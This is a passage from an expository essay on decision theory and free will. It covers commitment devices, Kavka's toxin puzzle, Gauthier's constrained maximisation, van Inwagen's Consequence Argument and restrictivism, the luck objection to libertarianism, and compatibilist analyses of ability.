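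Ulysses is the usual example of sophisticated choice. He would most like to sail past the Sirens unbound, hear them sing and go home to Ithaca, but he predicts that if he is free when he hears them, he will want to stay on their island. Suppose that at the start going home unbound is worth 10 to him, going home tied to the mast is worth 7 and staying with the Sirens is worth 0. He expects that he would stay if unbound, so he has his crew tie him to the mast. When he hears the song, his ranking changes and he begs them to release him. He does not choose against his new ranking, because he is tied up and cannot choose to stay.

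*Bounded Rationality with Subjective Evaluations in Enlivened but Truncated Decision Trees* (Hammond 2026) describes how Ulysses came to have this option. Earlier sailors thought they were choosing between a direct route home and a slower detour. Someone who knew only about the Sirens would take the detour. The sorceress Circe told Ulysses first that he could block everyone's ears with wax, and then that he could leave his own ears open if the crew tied him to the mast. The sailors who died had followed their rankings on a decision tree with a branch missing. Hammond compares them to the "potential addict" in his 1976 paper on changing tastes, but the sailors also lacked information that would have led them to avoid the island.

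### Paying to lose an option

Economists call an arrangement like Ulysses's ropes a commitment device. Some devices remove an option, and others penalise it. A worker who wants to save for retirement but each month prefers to spend the money can join a scheme that takes a share of her pay and charges her for withdrawals. If no such scheme exists and she hates breaking promises, she can promise a friend that she will save.

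Nava Ashraf, Dean Karlan and Wesley Yin tested whether people want devices that restrict their own later choices in *Tying Odysseus to the Mast* (2006). With a bank in the Philippines, they offered 710 randomly chosen clients a savings account that restricted withdrawals until the client reached a date or an amount she had set. Of these clients, 202 (28%) opened an account. After a year, average savings balances had grown by 81 percentage points more among clients offered the account, including those who declined, than in the control group.

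An agent whose ranking never changed would have little reason to lock up her own money. Women whose answers to an earlier survey suggested that their preferences would reverse with time were more likely to open a locked savings account, as we would expect if they foresaw the reversal. But some clients may have wanted the account to protect their savings from relatives who ask for loans. The choices of the 72% who declined are harder to interpret, since a client might decline because she doesn't foresee a reversal, trusts her own resolve or has no trouble saving.

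Laboratory experiments have tried to separate the types more directly. *Naïve, Resolute or Sophisticated?* (2007) classified most subjects as naive or resolute and very few as sophisticated. Hey and Panaccione later had subjects divide a sum of money in two stages, with a chance event in between. They found that most were resolute, a significant minority were sophisticated and few were naive. In both experiments, many people stuck to their plans, but dividing money in a laboratory is not much of a temptation, so the results may not carry over to stronger temptations such as the Sirens or cigarettes.

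### The toxin puzzle

In 1983 the philosopher Gregory Kavka devised a case in which the agent's ranking, unlike the television viewer's, need not change. A billionaire shows you a toxin that would make you painfully ill for a day but do no lasting harm. If at midnight tonight you intend to drink it tomorrow afternoon, he will pay you a million dollars tomorrow morning. You don't have to drink it to keep the money, but you may not make yourself form the intention by hiring a hypnotist or arranging a penalty for not drinking.

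Let the million be worth 100 and the illness cost 1.

| | Drink | Do not drink |
|---|---|---|
| Intended to at midnight | 99 | 100 |
| Did not intend to at midnight | −1 | 0 |

By the afternoon, the money is either in your account or not, and drinking lowers your payoff by 1 in both cases. If you know you will follow your ranking, you expect not to drink. But it is hard, and perhaps impossible, to intend to do something you are confident you won't do. So you fail to form the intention and get a payoff of 0, although you would gladly have drunk the toxin for a million dollars.

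The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that someone who superstitiously feared a jinx if she took the money without drinking could easily form the intention to drink. However, she could not adopt that fear deliberately, as a strategy. In *Mathematizing the Toxin Puzzle*, Wapner (2024) models the puzzle mathematically to find the best course of action, but concludes that the recommended action is irrational and so no use to a rational player.

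### Gauthier's constrained maximisation

The philosopher David Gauthier thought that a rational agent could drink the toxin. His argument began with cooperation between people. In *Morals by Agreement* (1986), he contrasted straightforward maximisers, who always choose the option they rank highest, with constrained maximisers, who cooperate with people they expect to cooperate in return, as long as this leaves them better off than if nobody cooperated.

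In Anna and Ben's giving game, each player gets $3 if both give and $2 if both keep, while someone who keeps alone gets $4 and leaves the giver with $1. Suppose half the players are constrained maximisers. When two of them meet, they recognise each other and both give 80% of the time. When a constrained maximiser meets a straightforward one, she mistakes him for a cooperator and gives 20% of the time. In all other cases both players keep their money. The average results are:

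- **Constrained maximiser:** 2 + 0.5 · 0.8 · 1 − 0.5 · 0.2 · 1 = $2.30
- **Straightforward maximiser:** 2 + 0.5 · 0.2 · 2 = $2.20

Constrained maximisers do better because they recognise each other. If straightforward maximisers could fool them 40% of the time, constrained maximisers would average $2.20 and straightforward ones $2.40, so it would pay to be straightforward. Gauthier concluded that it is rational to be a constrained maximiser if people can read each other well enough. More controversially, he also held that the acts this disposition requires are rational. On his view, Anna acts rationally when she gives to someone who is certain to give to her, even though she could have had $4 by not giving.

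Gauthier later applied the idea to choices made in sequence. Thoma illustrates this with an example from David Hume. Two farmers would each do better by helping each other harvest than by working alone. Farmer A's field ripens first. Once B has helped him, A would do even better by staying home when B's field is ready. B foresees this and doesn't help, so both harvest alone.

They could avoid this if A sincerely promised to help and B believed him. Gauthier proposed that when the time comes, A should keep his promise if doing so leaves him at least as well off as he would have been had he never made it. Without the promise, A would have harvested alone, so he should help B.

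The test gives the same answer for the toxin. You would have had 0 without the intention to drink, and you will have 99 if you drink, so you should drink. The test does not require people to carry out every plan. Someone whose threat fails may drop it if carrying it out would leave her worse off than never having made it.

### Whether drinking could be rational

One reply is that a person who drinks must have changed her ranking. If she values keeping to her plans at 2, drinking is worth 1 more to her than not drinking, so she maximises her utility by drinking. The Stanford Encyclopedia's entry on decision theory makes this point about resolute choice in general, suggesting that choosing against one's preferences to fulfil an earlier plan "would seem to defy the very notion of preference", and that any concern for integrity belongs in the description of the outcomes. In his later work, the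 philosopher Michael Bratman likewise suggests that when someone rationally ought to stick to a plan she no longer prefers, she may also be under rational pressure to change her preferences.

Such a person is possible, but Kavka's puzzle doesn't arise for her. She cares enough about her plans to predict at midnight that she will drink the toxin, so she can easily form the intention to drink it. The puzzle is about someone who cares only about the money and the illness, and giving that person other values doesn't solve it.

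Another reply is that drinking is irrational even though it paid to be the kind of person who drinks. Parfit took this view of dispositions like the one Gauthier recommends, and Moe's case supports him. Few people would think it rational to tell a robber to shoot one's children just because taking the drug that caused it was a good idea. Gauthier could answer that the drug bypassed Moe's reasoning, whereas the toxin drinker acts on her reasoning about her plan. But this difference does not explain what she achieves by drinking, since the money is already in her account and she would keep it if she poured the toxin away. Gauthier's argument shows why she should want to be someone who will drink, but it gives her much less reason to drink once the money has arrived.

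Gauthier and Parfit agree that someone could drink, since Parfit could not otherwise call drinking irrational. If she drinks with her ranking unchanged, she chooses against her utility function. Someone who thinks that preferences are whatever determines our choices would have to deny that this can happen.

The television viewer seems to have a better reason to keep to her plan, since many people think it rational to resist temptation but not to drink the toxin. By Gauthier's test, she should stop after one episode, because she then ranks stopping at 6, and without a resolution she would have watched nothing, which is worth only 3. Thoma objects that the viewer now ranks two episodes first, so by her own current ranking, a method of deciding that allowed her to watch both would be better than Gauthier's. Gauthier pointed out that people under temptation often still want to resist similar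 temptations in future. The viewer may want to stop at one episode every day from tomorrow on. But Thoma replies that the method she likes best would then make an exception for today.

McClennen tried to avoid the problem by treating the viewer's earlier and later selves as partners. Each ranks one episode above none, so they all gain if the later self keeps the resolution. Thoma argues that the comparison with two farmers fails. If the selves are separate agents, the later one never agreed to anything, like a farmer who returns from a break to find that a neighbour has harvested the rest of his field without asking. If they are one person, her new preferences replace the old ones, and keeping the resolution would be like a farmer insisting on helping a neighbour who no longer wants the help he promised.

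Thoma thinks preferences may not be the right standard. The viewer's ranking after one episode might misrepresent her more basic desires, such as wanting to finish her work. If so, she can resist the second episode simply because doing so serves those desires, though she would still be choosing against her ranking.

Bratman separates temptation from the toxin case by asking how the agent will see things when her plan is over. The viewer will regret watching a second episode, so Bratman's condition supports sticking to her plan. Someone who doesn't drink the toxin will be healthy and a million dollars richer, with nothing to regret, so the condition doesn't support drinking it.

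The condition also helps with Warren Quinn's "self-torturer", who wears a device with settings from 0 to 1,000. Each week he may move up one setting for $10,000, but he can never go back. He cannot feel the difference between neighbouring settings, so he always prefers the next one. At 1,000 he would be in agony and would give up the money to return to 0. His preferences go in a circle, so he has no utility function to act against, but to avoid agony he has to refuse a step he prefers. Bratman would have him choose a stopping point and keep to it. Sergio Tenenbaum and Diana Raffman think he needs no such plan. Similarly, someone surfing the web before finishing a memo has to stop in time, but no particular second is the right one, and she can stop at any of them even though one more second would do no harm.

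### Professor Procrastinate

In *Oughts, Options, and Actualism* (1986), Frank Jackson and Robert Pargetter imagined a professor deciding whether to review a book. He is the best person for the job, so the best outcome would be for him to accept and write the review. But if he accepts, he will keep putting it off and never finish, although nothing will prevent him from writing it. If he declines, someone less qualified will write an adequate review. Let the outcomes be worth 10 if he accepts and writes, 6 if he declines, and 0 if he accepts and does not write.

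Jackson and Pargetter hold that he ought to decline, because what matters is what he would actually do after accepting. This view is called actualism. Possibilists hold that he ought to accept, because accepting and writing the review is the best thing he can do. If he were unsure whether he would write it, an actualist could tell him to accept when the probability that he would was above 0.6, since accepting would then be worth more than 6 on average.

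Possibilists object that actualism lets people escape duties through their own faults. A more reliable colleague would have to accept, while Procrastinate may decline because he is lazy. Actualists answer that if he accepts, the book's author gets no review at all. Jackson and Pargetter therefore hold that he ought to accept and write but ought not to accept, which sounds contradictory. They reply that the two judgements compare different options. Accepting and writing is better than any other complete course of action, but accepting is worse than declining, given what would follow.

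Douglas Portmore, among others, has defended a compromise on which the right choice depends on what the professor can settle now. If some decision he could make today, perhaps a firm resolution or a promise to the editor, would lead him to write the review, he should make it and accept. If he would put the work off whatever he decided today, he should treat his future delay as he would treat a colleague's and decline. This seems the right advice for today, but it does not follow that he can treat the delay as a fixed fact next month. If he has accepted and is sitting at his desk, he still has to decide whether to write, even if he predicts that he won't.

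Suppose that by then he would rather do anything than write. The possibilist who told him to accept assumed that he could still write the review, either by acting against that preference or by changing it. If he can do neither, he never had the option of accepting and writing, so a possibilist would also have to tell him to decline.

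## Whether a settled preference removes the ability to do otherwise

Suppose Professor Procrastinate is at his desk, and nothing stops him from writing a review except that he would rather do anything else. Most people would say he can still write it. In *Thinking about Free Will*, Peter van Inwagen describes coming to doubt such claims. He concluded that someone who sees every reason to do A and no reason to do B is unable to do B. He then extended this to people who see reasons on both sides but think one side clearly and decisively outweighs the other. Van Inwagen thinks these conclusions follow from the same principles that lead philosophers to incompatibilism, though they don't depend on determinism.

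### The Consequence Argument

Van Inwagen's *Metaphysics* (2009) compares a person making a decision to a traveller at a fork in the road. Having free will means being able, at least sometimes, to take more than one of the forks.

Suppose determinism is true, and a prisoner who will in fact stay in her cell is able to escape. Then she can bring about a future in which she escapes. That future would have to break off abruptly from the actual past, follow from a past that was different all the way back to the Big Bang, or obey different laws of nature. Van Inwagen thinks she obviously can't bring about any of these.

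His formal version is called the Consequence Argument. In it, □p means that p is true in all possible circumstances, and p → q means that it is not the case that p is true and q false. Np means "p, and no one has, or ever had, any choice about whether p". There are two rules:

- **Alpha:** from □p, infer Np.
- **Beta:** from Np and N(p → q), infer Nq.

According to Alpha, nobody has a choice about a necessary truth, such as that 2 + 2 = 4. Beta also seems plausible. If nobody has a choice about whether a storm comes tonight, or about whether the harbour will flood if it comes, then it seems nobody has a choice about the flood.

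Let P₀ be a complete description of the world at some moment before people existed, let L be all the laws of nature, and let P be any truth, such as that Anna goes to the concert.

| Step | Claim | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | □((P₀ & L) → P) | determinism |
| 2 | □(P₀ → (L → P)) | from 1, by logic |
| 3 | N(P₀ → (L → P)) | from 2, by Alpha |
| 4 | NP₀ | premise: nobody has a choice about the distant past |
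| 5 | N(L → P) | from 3 and 4, by Beta |
| 6 | NL | premise: nobody has a choice about the laws |
| 7 | NP | from 5 and 6, by Beta |

So if determinism is true, nobody ever had a choice about whether Anna would go to the concert. The argument doesn't depend on her preferences. If she had gone to the film against her ranking in a deterministic world, the same steps would show that she had no choice about that either. An agent could therefore act against its utility function and still be unable to do otherwise.

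Some compatibilists, including David Lewis, dispute the premises about the past and the laws. Other critics have attacked Beta.

### The coin nobody tossed

In 1996 Thomas McKay and David Johnson showed that Beta is invalid as van Inwagen first stated it. Hausmann's *How to Make Beta Better* (2025) sets out their reasoning. Alpha and Beta together imply agglomeration, the principle that if nobody has a choice about p (Np) and nobody has a choice about q (Nq), then nobody has a choice about "p and q" (N(p & q)). The derivation starts from the logical truth p → (q → (p & q)). By Alpha, nobody has a choice about it. Applying Beta with Np gives N(q → (p & q)), and applying it again with Nq gives N(p & q).

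But agglomeration is false. Suppose Sally could toss a fair coin but leaves it in her pocket. Nobody has a choice about the fact that the coin does not fall heads, because nobody can make a fair coin fall heads. For the same reason, nobody has a choice about the fact that it does not fall tails. Yet Sally has a choice about the fact that it falls neither heads nor tails, since she could have tossed it. Alpha seems undeniable, so Beta must be the invalid rule.

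Van Inwagen responded by changing what N means. He now calls a truth "untouchable" if no human being has ever been able to act in such a way that it *might* have been false. If Sally had tossed the coin, it might have fallen heads, so "the coin did not fall heads" is not an untouchable truth. The same goes for tails, so both premises of the counterexample are false under the new definition.

A rival reading replaces "might" with "would", so that Sally has a choice about a truth only if she can do something that would make it false. Waldrop (2022), in *A Problem for Counterfactual Sufficiency*, objects to this reading. Suppose Sally tosses the coin and it falls heads. In the most popular logic for counterfactuals, "if she tossed it, it would fall heads" is then true simply because both things happened. The reading therefore implies that she was able to make the coin fall heads, although tossing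 a fair coin gives nobody control over how it lands.

Van Inwagen is less confident in the repaired rule than he once was in the original. Hausmann thinks van Inwagen should be more confident, and derives the rule from standard principles about what would or might have happened. But Hausmann does not try to settle whether the premises about the past and the laws are true under N's new meaning.

Incompatibilists may not need Beta. In *When the Will Is Free*, Fischer and Ravizza (1992) argue from two other principles. One is that nobody can do something if, were they to do it, the past would have been different. The other is that nobody can do something if, were they to do it, an actual law of nature would not have held. If determinism is true and Anna goes to the concert, she could not have gone to the film instead, because either the past or the laws would have had to be different. Fischer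 and Ravizza do not regard this argument as conclusive, but they use it to deny van Inwagen's claim that every incompatibilist must accept Beta, a claim he needs for his next argument.

### Nightingale and the telephone

In *When Is the Will Free?* (1989), van Inwagen applied a version of Beta to one person at one time. If someone now has no choice about p, and now has no choice about p → q, then she now has no choice about q. One of his examples is a man called Nightingale, who is anxiously waiting for a telephone call. The phone rings. Nightingale very much wants to answer it and has no desire not to. The argument goes:

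1. Nightingale now has no choice about the fact that he very much wants to answer and has no desire not to.
2. He now has no choice about the fact that if he very much wants to answer and has no desire not to, he will answer.
3. So he now has no choice about whether he will answer.

Van Inwagen argues in the same way about acts that a person considers morally indefensible, and about acts that seem so obviously right that she performs them without thinking, like picking up a phone when no particular call is expected. He thinks these cover most of what people do. He leaves room for freedom only where the agent faces a conflict and it is not obvious to her, even after reflection, what to do:

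- She wants two incompatible things and has no reason to favour either. Philosophers name such cases after Buridan's ass, which stood between two equal piles of hay. Van Inwagen includes choices such as vanilla or chocolate ice cream.
- Her duty or general policy conflicts with what she feels like doing.
- She must choose between values that she cannot measure against each other.

Fischer and Ravizza call this view restrictivism. *A Regress Argument for Restrictive Incompatibilism* (Vander Laan 2001) reports that van Inwagen has estimated, though apparently not in print, that most of us are free about three times a week. The compatibilist Daniel Dennett thanked van Inwagen for a "lovely *reductio*" of incompatibilism, meaning that a theory with this consequence must be false. Fischer and Ravizza doubt the estimate, since conflicts might be at least as common as the other cases.

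Van Inwagen thinks people can be responsible for what they could not avoid doing at the time, so he does not conclude that responsibility is rare. A drunk driver may be unable to swerve in time to avoid a pedestrian, but we blame him because he was able to avoid driving drunk. Likewise, a corrupt politician who can no longer refuse a bribe may be responsible for taking it if he made himself corrupt through free choices when he was young. In *Free Will and Moral Responsibility* (2025), van Inwagen still holds that responsibility requires some occasion on which the person could have done otherwise. Harry Frankfurt's well-known cases have led many philosophers to reject that claim.

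Fischer and Ravizza reply with the example of Betty, who grew up mildly patriotic in a small town and never had to choose between her patriotism and anything else. When a foreign agent mistakes her for a soldier and offers to buy secrets from her, she refuses at once. We would ordinarily give her credit for this, but no earlier conflict explains her character. If van Inwagen says she must have faced many small conflicts without noticing, he has to give up the claim that such conflicts are rare.

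### A maximiser with one best option

Nightingale has no desire to let the phone ring, whereas Anna would quite like to see the film, which is worth 6 to her. The argument has to rely on van Inwagen's stronger conclusion, that people cannot choose what they take to be clearly outweighed. For a utility maximiser with a unique best option, it becomes:

1. Anna now has no choice about the fact that she ranks the concert above everything else on her menu.
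2. She now has no choice about the fact that if she ranks the concert highest, she will go to it.
3. So she now has no choice about going to the concert.

This leaves a maximiser even less freedom than van Inwagen leaves the rest of us. If two options tie for first place, she is like Buridan's ass. But if her utilities already take her duties into account, a conflict between duty and inclination leaves one option ranked first. If she cannot compare two values at all, her preferences are incomplete and she has no utility function. These last two kinds of conflict therefore leave room for freedom only in people who have not settled their ranking.

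A shorter argument can seem to establish the same conclusion. Necessarily, if a maximiser prefers the concert, she goes to it. Anna is a maximiser and prefers the concert, so she must go.

Anna's preference for concerts does not imply that she is unable to choose something else, just as being a vegetarian does not imply being unable to order a steak. If p is "Anna prefers concerts", q is "Anna chooses a concert", and □ means "necessarily", then □(p → q) and p together imply q, but not □q. Deriving □q would require □p, and Anna's preference for concerts is not a necessary truth.

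Van Inwagen's argument avoids this mistake with a separate premise that the agent has no choice about what she wants. But it is hard to find a meaning of "ranks highest" that makes both premises plausible. Suppose Anna's ranking is total in Hausman's sense. If such a ranking fixes her choice by definition, the conditional in premise 2 is a necessary truth, and Alpha guarantees that she has no choice about it. But if her ranking is whatever determines where she goes, someone who thinks she has a choice about where she goes will also think she has a choice about her ranking, and will reject premise 1.

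Suppose instead that her ranking is a judgement she made before the phone rang or the doors opened. It is then more plausible that she has no choice about it now. But premise 2 becomes doubtful, because people seem able to act against such judgements, as Sam does when he goes on drinking.

### Doing otherwise to prove a point

Fischer and Ravizza think that Nightingale can let the phone ring. He might worry that he isn't free to do so, and this worry could give him a reason to wait until the fifth ring to prove that he can. Similarly, the ancient philosopher Alexander suggested that if a prophet predicted that a wise man would necessarily do something sensible, the man might refuse in order to show his freedom.

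They claim that Nightingale can let the phone ring if he can form the desire to do so, can try to act on it, and would succeed if he tried. They do not claim that he actually has this desire. They accept, at least for the sake of argument, that nobody acts without some desire to do so. But this does not show that Nightingale is unable to let the phone ring, just as the impossibility of sitting while standing does not show that a seated person is unable to get up.

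One objection to Fischer and Ravizza is that they have changed the example. Van Inwagen asked what Nightingale can do when he has no desire to let the phone ring, but they describe what he would do if he had one. They reply that what he would do with different desires is relevant as long as he can acquire them in time.

The disagreement is partly about when Nightingale has his unopposed desire. If van Inwagen means only that Nightingale has it at the instant the phone rings, then Nightingale plausibly has no choice about having it, but he might change his mind before the fifth ring, so the desire does not guarantee that he will answer at once. If van Inwagen means that the desire lasts through the next few seconds, then it is more plausible that Nightingale will answer, but he may have a choice about whether it lasts that long.

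Even if the reply succeeds, it doesn't show that anyone can act against her preferences. Suppose Anna decides to prove that she is free by going to the film, and this adds 5 to its utility. The film is now worth 11 and the concert 10, so her ranking has changed and she follows the new one. If proving her freedom adds only 2, the film is worth 8. If she still went, she would be acting against her ranking, but the wish to prove a point would not explain how she overcame her stronger preference for the concert.

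### The regress of desires

Van Inwagen answered in 1994 that people can seldom acquire the desires Fischer and Ravizza have in mind. He thought that in his own life, when he found an act repugnant, he rarely had even a potential motive available that could have led him to do it. Fischer and Ravizza replied that a person may be able to summon a motive even when it is not close to her mind. For example, they thought that even an unmusical person who dislikes Scottish music has the power to practise the bagpipes.

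Vander Laan tries to settle the matter with a regress. He starts from the principle that nobody performs an action unless, shortly beforehand, they had some desire to perform it. Suppose Peter hears his phone ring and has no desire to ignore it. By the principle, he can ignore it only if he can form a desire to. But forming a desire on purpose is also an action, so he must first want to form it. If he doesn't, he must be able to form a desire to form a desire to ignore the phone, and so on.

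At each stage, Peter either already has the required desire or has to form it. Vander Laan thinks people rarely have a desire to ignore the phone, even more rarely want to form such a desire, and probably never have desires five levels up. Peter also cannot form the whole infinite series, because most of the desires would be too complicated for him to have, he could not hold infinitely many at once, and he would run out of time, since each must come before the next. Vander Laan concludes that people are rarely free, though perhaps more often than van Inwagen thinks. Even someone who was free 32 times a day, for less than a minute each time, would be free for less than 4% of her waking hours.

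Vander Laan considers several ways to avoid the restrictivist conclusion. One is that some people always have a slight wish not to answer the phone, and they may be able to strengthen it. A restrictivist can respond that people act only on desires that are stronger than any opposing desire, and that they rarely want to strengthen the weaker one. Vander Laan admits that this may oversimplify action, since someone might do her duty by concentrating on it, even while her desire to do it remains weaker. Another proposal is that people have many background desires that they are not thinking about, as an engineer busy with a project may still want to go to Scotland. Vander Laan doubts that a background desire can lead to action before it comes to mind.

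The argument also assumes that Peter could acquire the desire to ignore the phone only by trying to, but people often acquire desires as a side effect of something else they wanted to do. Peter might want to recall a lecture on free will, and recalling it might make him want to let the phone ring. This would stop the regress, but it gives him control over his desires only if he has some idea of where his thoughts will lead.

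The regress is more serious for a utility maximiser. Even if Anna has some desire to change her ranking, she will change it only if doing so ranks highest. By her present utilities, coming to prefer the film would lead to an evening worth 6 instead of 10. Unless the change has some other benefit, she will choose to leave her ranking as it is.

### Acts one cannot bring oneself to will

Dennett says he could not torture innocent people for a small sum of money. He means that, given his character, he could not choose to do it, even though he would be physically able to. Frankfurt calls such acts unthinkable and points out that they need not be immoral. The philosopher Keith Lehrer described people who cannot bring themselves to do something harmless because of a pathological aversion to it.

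Fischer and Ravizza accept that some acts are "unwillable" in this way, but they deny van Inwagen's claim that nobody is able to do anything she considers morally indefensible. Saint Augustine wrote that as a boy he stole pears he did not want, and that he loved the wrongness of the theft. In Dostoevsky's *Crime and Punishment*, Raskolnikov is disgusted by the idea of murdering a pawnbroker but does it to find out whether he dares. A novel is weak evidence of what real people can do. But Augustine did steal the pears, so van Inwagen's claim implies that he saw something defensible in the theft.

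The philosopher Susan Wolf imagined someone who could get up one day, ring the doorbell of a neighbour he liked and punch him on the nose. She thought a person might have to be insane even to have this ability. Dennett similarly interpreted Martin Luther's statement that he could do no other. He took Luther to mean that he saw so clearly what he should do that he would have had to be mad to do anything else, and since he wasn't mad, he couldn't.

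Fischer and Ravizza think both philosophers confuse having an ability with using it. Someone can be able to drink too much without being a drunkard, or to run away from a battle without being a coward. A person can also be able to punch a neighbour for no reason without being insane, even if only an insane person would ever do it. They add that people may have such an ability even if they wouldn't want it.

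It is hard to tell whether an agent is unable to will an act or just ranks it very low. If Dennett refused ten dollars to torture someone but accepted a billion, this would not show that he had been able to accept the ten, because he may have been unable to choose torture until the offer gave him a strong enough motive. The difference affects which acts belong on a list of his options. If he is able to accept the ten dollars, his refusal is a choice between two options, but if he cannot bring himself to accept, torture should be left off the list, along with the things he is physically unable to do.

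### Torn decisions

In this debate, libertarians are incompatibilists who believe that people have free will, so they think that some human actions are undetermined. McCann (1997) writes in *On When the Will is Free* that libertarians generally consider most or all of our decisions free, and argues that they can meet van Inwagen's challenge.

Robert Kane, one of the best-known libertarians, makes a more limited claim. He allows that a person's character may determine much of what she does, but he holds that her freedom depends on "self-forming actions", which she performs when she is torn between two courses and which help to make her the person she is. His main example is a businesswoman on her way to an important meeting who sees an assault in an alley. She feels morally obliged to stop and help, but she is also ambitious and wants to hurry on.

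Kane suggests that this conflict stirs up indeterminism in her brain, so nothing settles in advance what she will decide. She is making two efforts at once, one to do the right thing and one to get to her meeting, and each interferes with the other. Whichever effort succeeds, she will have done something she was trying to do, for her own reasons. He compares her to a man who swings his arm at a glass table, intending to break it. If the glass breaks, the man is responsible for breaking it, even if it was a matter of chance whether it would.

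Before the businesswoman decides, neither course ranks higher for her, and by deciding she makes one set of reasons the one she wants to act on more. She therefore does not act against a settled ranking. Kane, like van Inwagen, locates freedom in choices that the agent's preferences leave open, so his account does not support the view that Anna can choose the film while firmly preferring the concert.

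### If the same agent could have done either

The businesswoman's decision is open to the luck objection. Until she decides, all her beliefs, desires and efforts are compatible with either choice. If she stops to help, nothing about her beforehand explains why she stopped rather than hurrying on, so it can seem to be luck that she did the right thing.

Van Inwagen believes in free will but finds this objection so powerful that he calls free will a mystery. Shabo's *Why Free Will Remains a Mystery* presents van Inwagen's "rollback" argument through a woman called Clara, who is deciding whether to accept a bet by turning a key. There is a 50% chance that she will. Suppose she turns it, and we then return the world to its state just before her decision and let events run again, several hundred times. She will turn the key in about half the replays, and nothing before the decision will differ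 between those replays and the rest. After watching hundreds of them, we would find it hard to believe that the outcome of the next one was up to Clara.

The philosopher Laura Ekstrom replied that the argument depends on two meanings of "chance". An undetermined act happens by chance in the sense that its probability beforehand was less than 1. It need not be unplanned or purposeless, which is the sense of "chance" that would rule out free will.

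Shabo therefore restates the objection without using "chance" or "luck". If Clara turns the key, a machine uses quantum events to light either a red lamp, which doubles her stake, or a white one, which loses it. Scientists have also secretly put a small device in her brain. It works half the time, and when it does, it scrambles the signals that lead to her decision and makes each choice equally likely. Shabo then argues in steps:

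1. Once Clara has turned the key, it is not up to her which lamp lights.
2. When the device works, her choice is no more up to her than the lamp is.
3. When the device fails, her choice is no more up to her than when it works.
4. So her choice is not up to her even when the device fails.

A libertarian will probably reject the claim in step 3, because Clara decides for her own reasons when the device fails but may not really be deciding when it works. Shabo accepts these differences but denies that they are enough. Clara had reasons both for accepting the bet and for declining it, and her acting on one set does not show that it was up to her which set prevailed. Kane's account faces the same problem. It explains why either choice would be the businesswoman's own, since she was trying to make both. But both efforts are present in every replay, so they do not explain how she controls which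 one succeeds.

Shabo claims that libertarians must explain how undetermined actions differ from randomised ones, though he does not claim to have proved that undetermined actions can never be free. Some libertarians say that the agent herself, rather than any event inside her, causes the decision. But this does not obviously help, because in a replay where she decides the other way, the same agent causes that decision too.

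Ekstrom suggests that people are troubled by the lack of a contrastive explanation, an explanation of why Clara accepted the bet rather than declining it. She is not sure that free agency requires one. If it did, no undetermined choice could be free, because any earlier difference that fully explained the contrast would also have settled the choice. However, such an explanation is easier to do without when the agent is torn, since her reasons would then make sense of either choice.

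If Anna's ranking is settled, the replays are less evenly divided. Suppose her choices follow the logit rule with λ = 2 and she goes to the film about once in 3,000 replays. The film is worth 6 to her, which gives her a reason to go, but she has the same reason in the replays where she goes to the concert. A libertarian who thinks she is in control the one time she chooses the film has to explain how that choice differs from a random lapse. Her utilities and beliefs can't explain the difference, because they are the same in every replay.

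## Compatibilist accounts of doing otherwise

Compatibilists think Anna can be free in a deterministic world, where every replay ends with her at the concert. Suppose she lives in such a world, and the concert is worth 10 to her and the film 6. Traditional compatibilists hold that she could still have gone to the film. Other compatibilists hold that she can be responsible for her choice even if she could not have done so.

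### If she had chosen to

In 1748 David Hume described liberty as a power of acting or not acting "according to the determinations of the will". He said that everyone who is not "a prisoner and in chains" has this power. In the twentieth century G. E. Moore and A. J. Ayer defended a similar idea, called the conditional analysis. According to this analysis, an agent is able to do something if and only if she would do it if she chose to. Some versions replace "chose" with "tried" or "wanted". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Abilities* (2010) notes that the analysis is roughly right about most of what people can and cannot do.

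Anna meets the condition. If she had chosen the film, she would have bought a ticket and watched it. *Dispositional Abilities* (Whittle 2010) explains that determinism does not threaten this kind of ability, because we test for it by considering situations in which the agent chooses differently. The past or the laws would have to be different in those situations, but the analysis does not require them to stay the same.

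The analysis also does not specify what would have led Anna to choose the film. If her utilities and beliefs determine her choices, then her utilities or her beliefs would have had to be different. So she can be able to do otherwise, in this sense, even if she cannot choose the film while the concert ranks higher.

In 1968 Keith Lehrer gave a counterexample. Someone offers him a bowl of small red sugar balls, to which he has a pathological aversion, perhaps because they remind him of drops of blood. If he chose to take one, he would take it. But he cannot bring himself to choose one, so he is unable to take one. Whittle gives the simpler example of a man in a coma, who might well walk if he chose to.

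Anna's mild preference for the concert seems nothing like the aversion in Lehrer's example. The conditional analysis misses this difference because Anna and the person in Lehrer's example would both do otherwise if they chose to.

Donald Davidson tried to repair the analysis by removing choice from it. On his version, a person can do something intentionally if she would do it given desires and beliefs that made it reasonable. This makes explicit that Anna's ability concerns what she would do with other desires. The sugar balls are still a counterexample, because Lehrer's aversion also prevents him from wanting one.

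Christopher Peacocke kept the conditional and added that the agent's trying must be a close possibility, meaning that we could not safely rely on the agent not trying. The encyclopedia gives a counterexample in which someone's aversion is an unpredictable mood. The mood could lift at any moment, so her trying to take a sugar ball is a close possibility, but while the mood lasts, she is as unable to take one as Lehrer is.

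### Abilities as dispositions

The conditional analysis can also imply that people lack abilities they have. When a good golfer tries to make an easy putt and misses, it is false that she would have made it if she had tried. Most people would still say that she is able to make such putts.

Michael Smith, Kadri Vihvelin and Michael Fara explain abilities in terms of dispositions, such as the fragility of a glass. Turyn (2026) explains in *Masked Abilities and the Four-Case Manipulation Argument* that this approach attracts compatibilists because a glass can be fragile even if the past and the laws of nature guarantee that it never breaks. Similarly, for Vihvelin, being able to do something is being disposed to do it as a result of trying, and people can have such a disposition without ever using it.

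Dispositions can also survive interference. A glass packed in styrofoam is still fragile, although it won't break when someone drops it. Philosophers call the packing a mask. Handcuffs likewise mask a person's ability to lift a weight without removing that ability.

Vihvelin distinguishes narrow abilities, which depend only on what the agent is like, from wide abilities, which also require suitable surroundings. Someone who knows how to ride a bicycle keeps the narrow ability when an obstacle deprives her of the wide one. According to a review of Vihvelin's 2013 book *Causes, Laws, and Free Will* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, something is an obstacle to an act only if the agent would have failed had she tried with that thing present. By this test, Anna's preference for the concert is not an obstacle to going to the film, because she would get there if she tried while still preferring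 the concert. But the test does not settle whether she can try, and Fara acknowledges that his own account applies only to things people do by trying to do them.

Whittle argues that dispositions do not establish compatibilism. She distinguishes global abilities, which concern a wide range of circumstances, from local ones, which concern particular circumstances. For example, Sally, who freezes whenever her aunt is present, has the global ability to sing but lacks the local ability to sing in front of her aunt. An incompatibilist can agree that people in a deterministic world have many unused global abilities, and object only that they lack the local ability to do otherwise in their exact circumstances.

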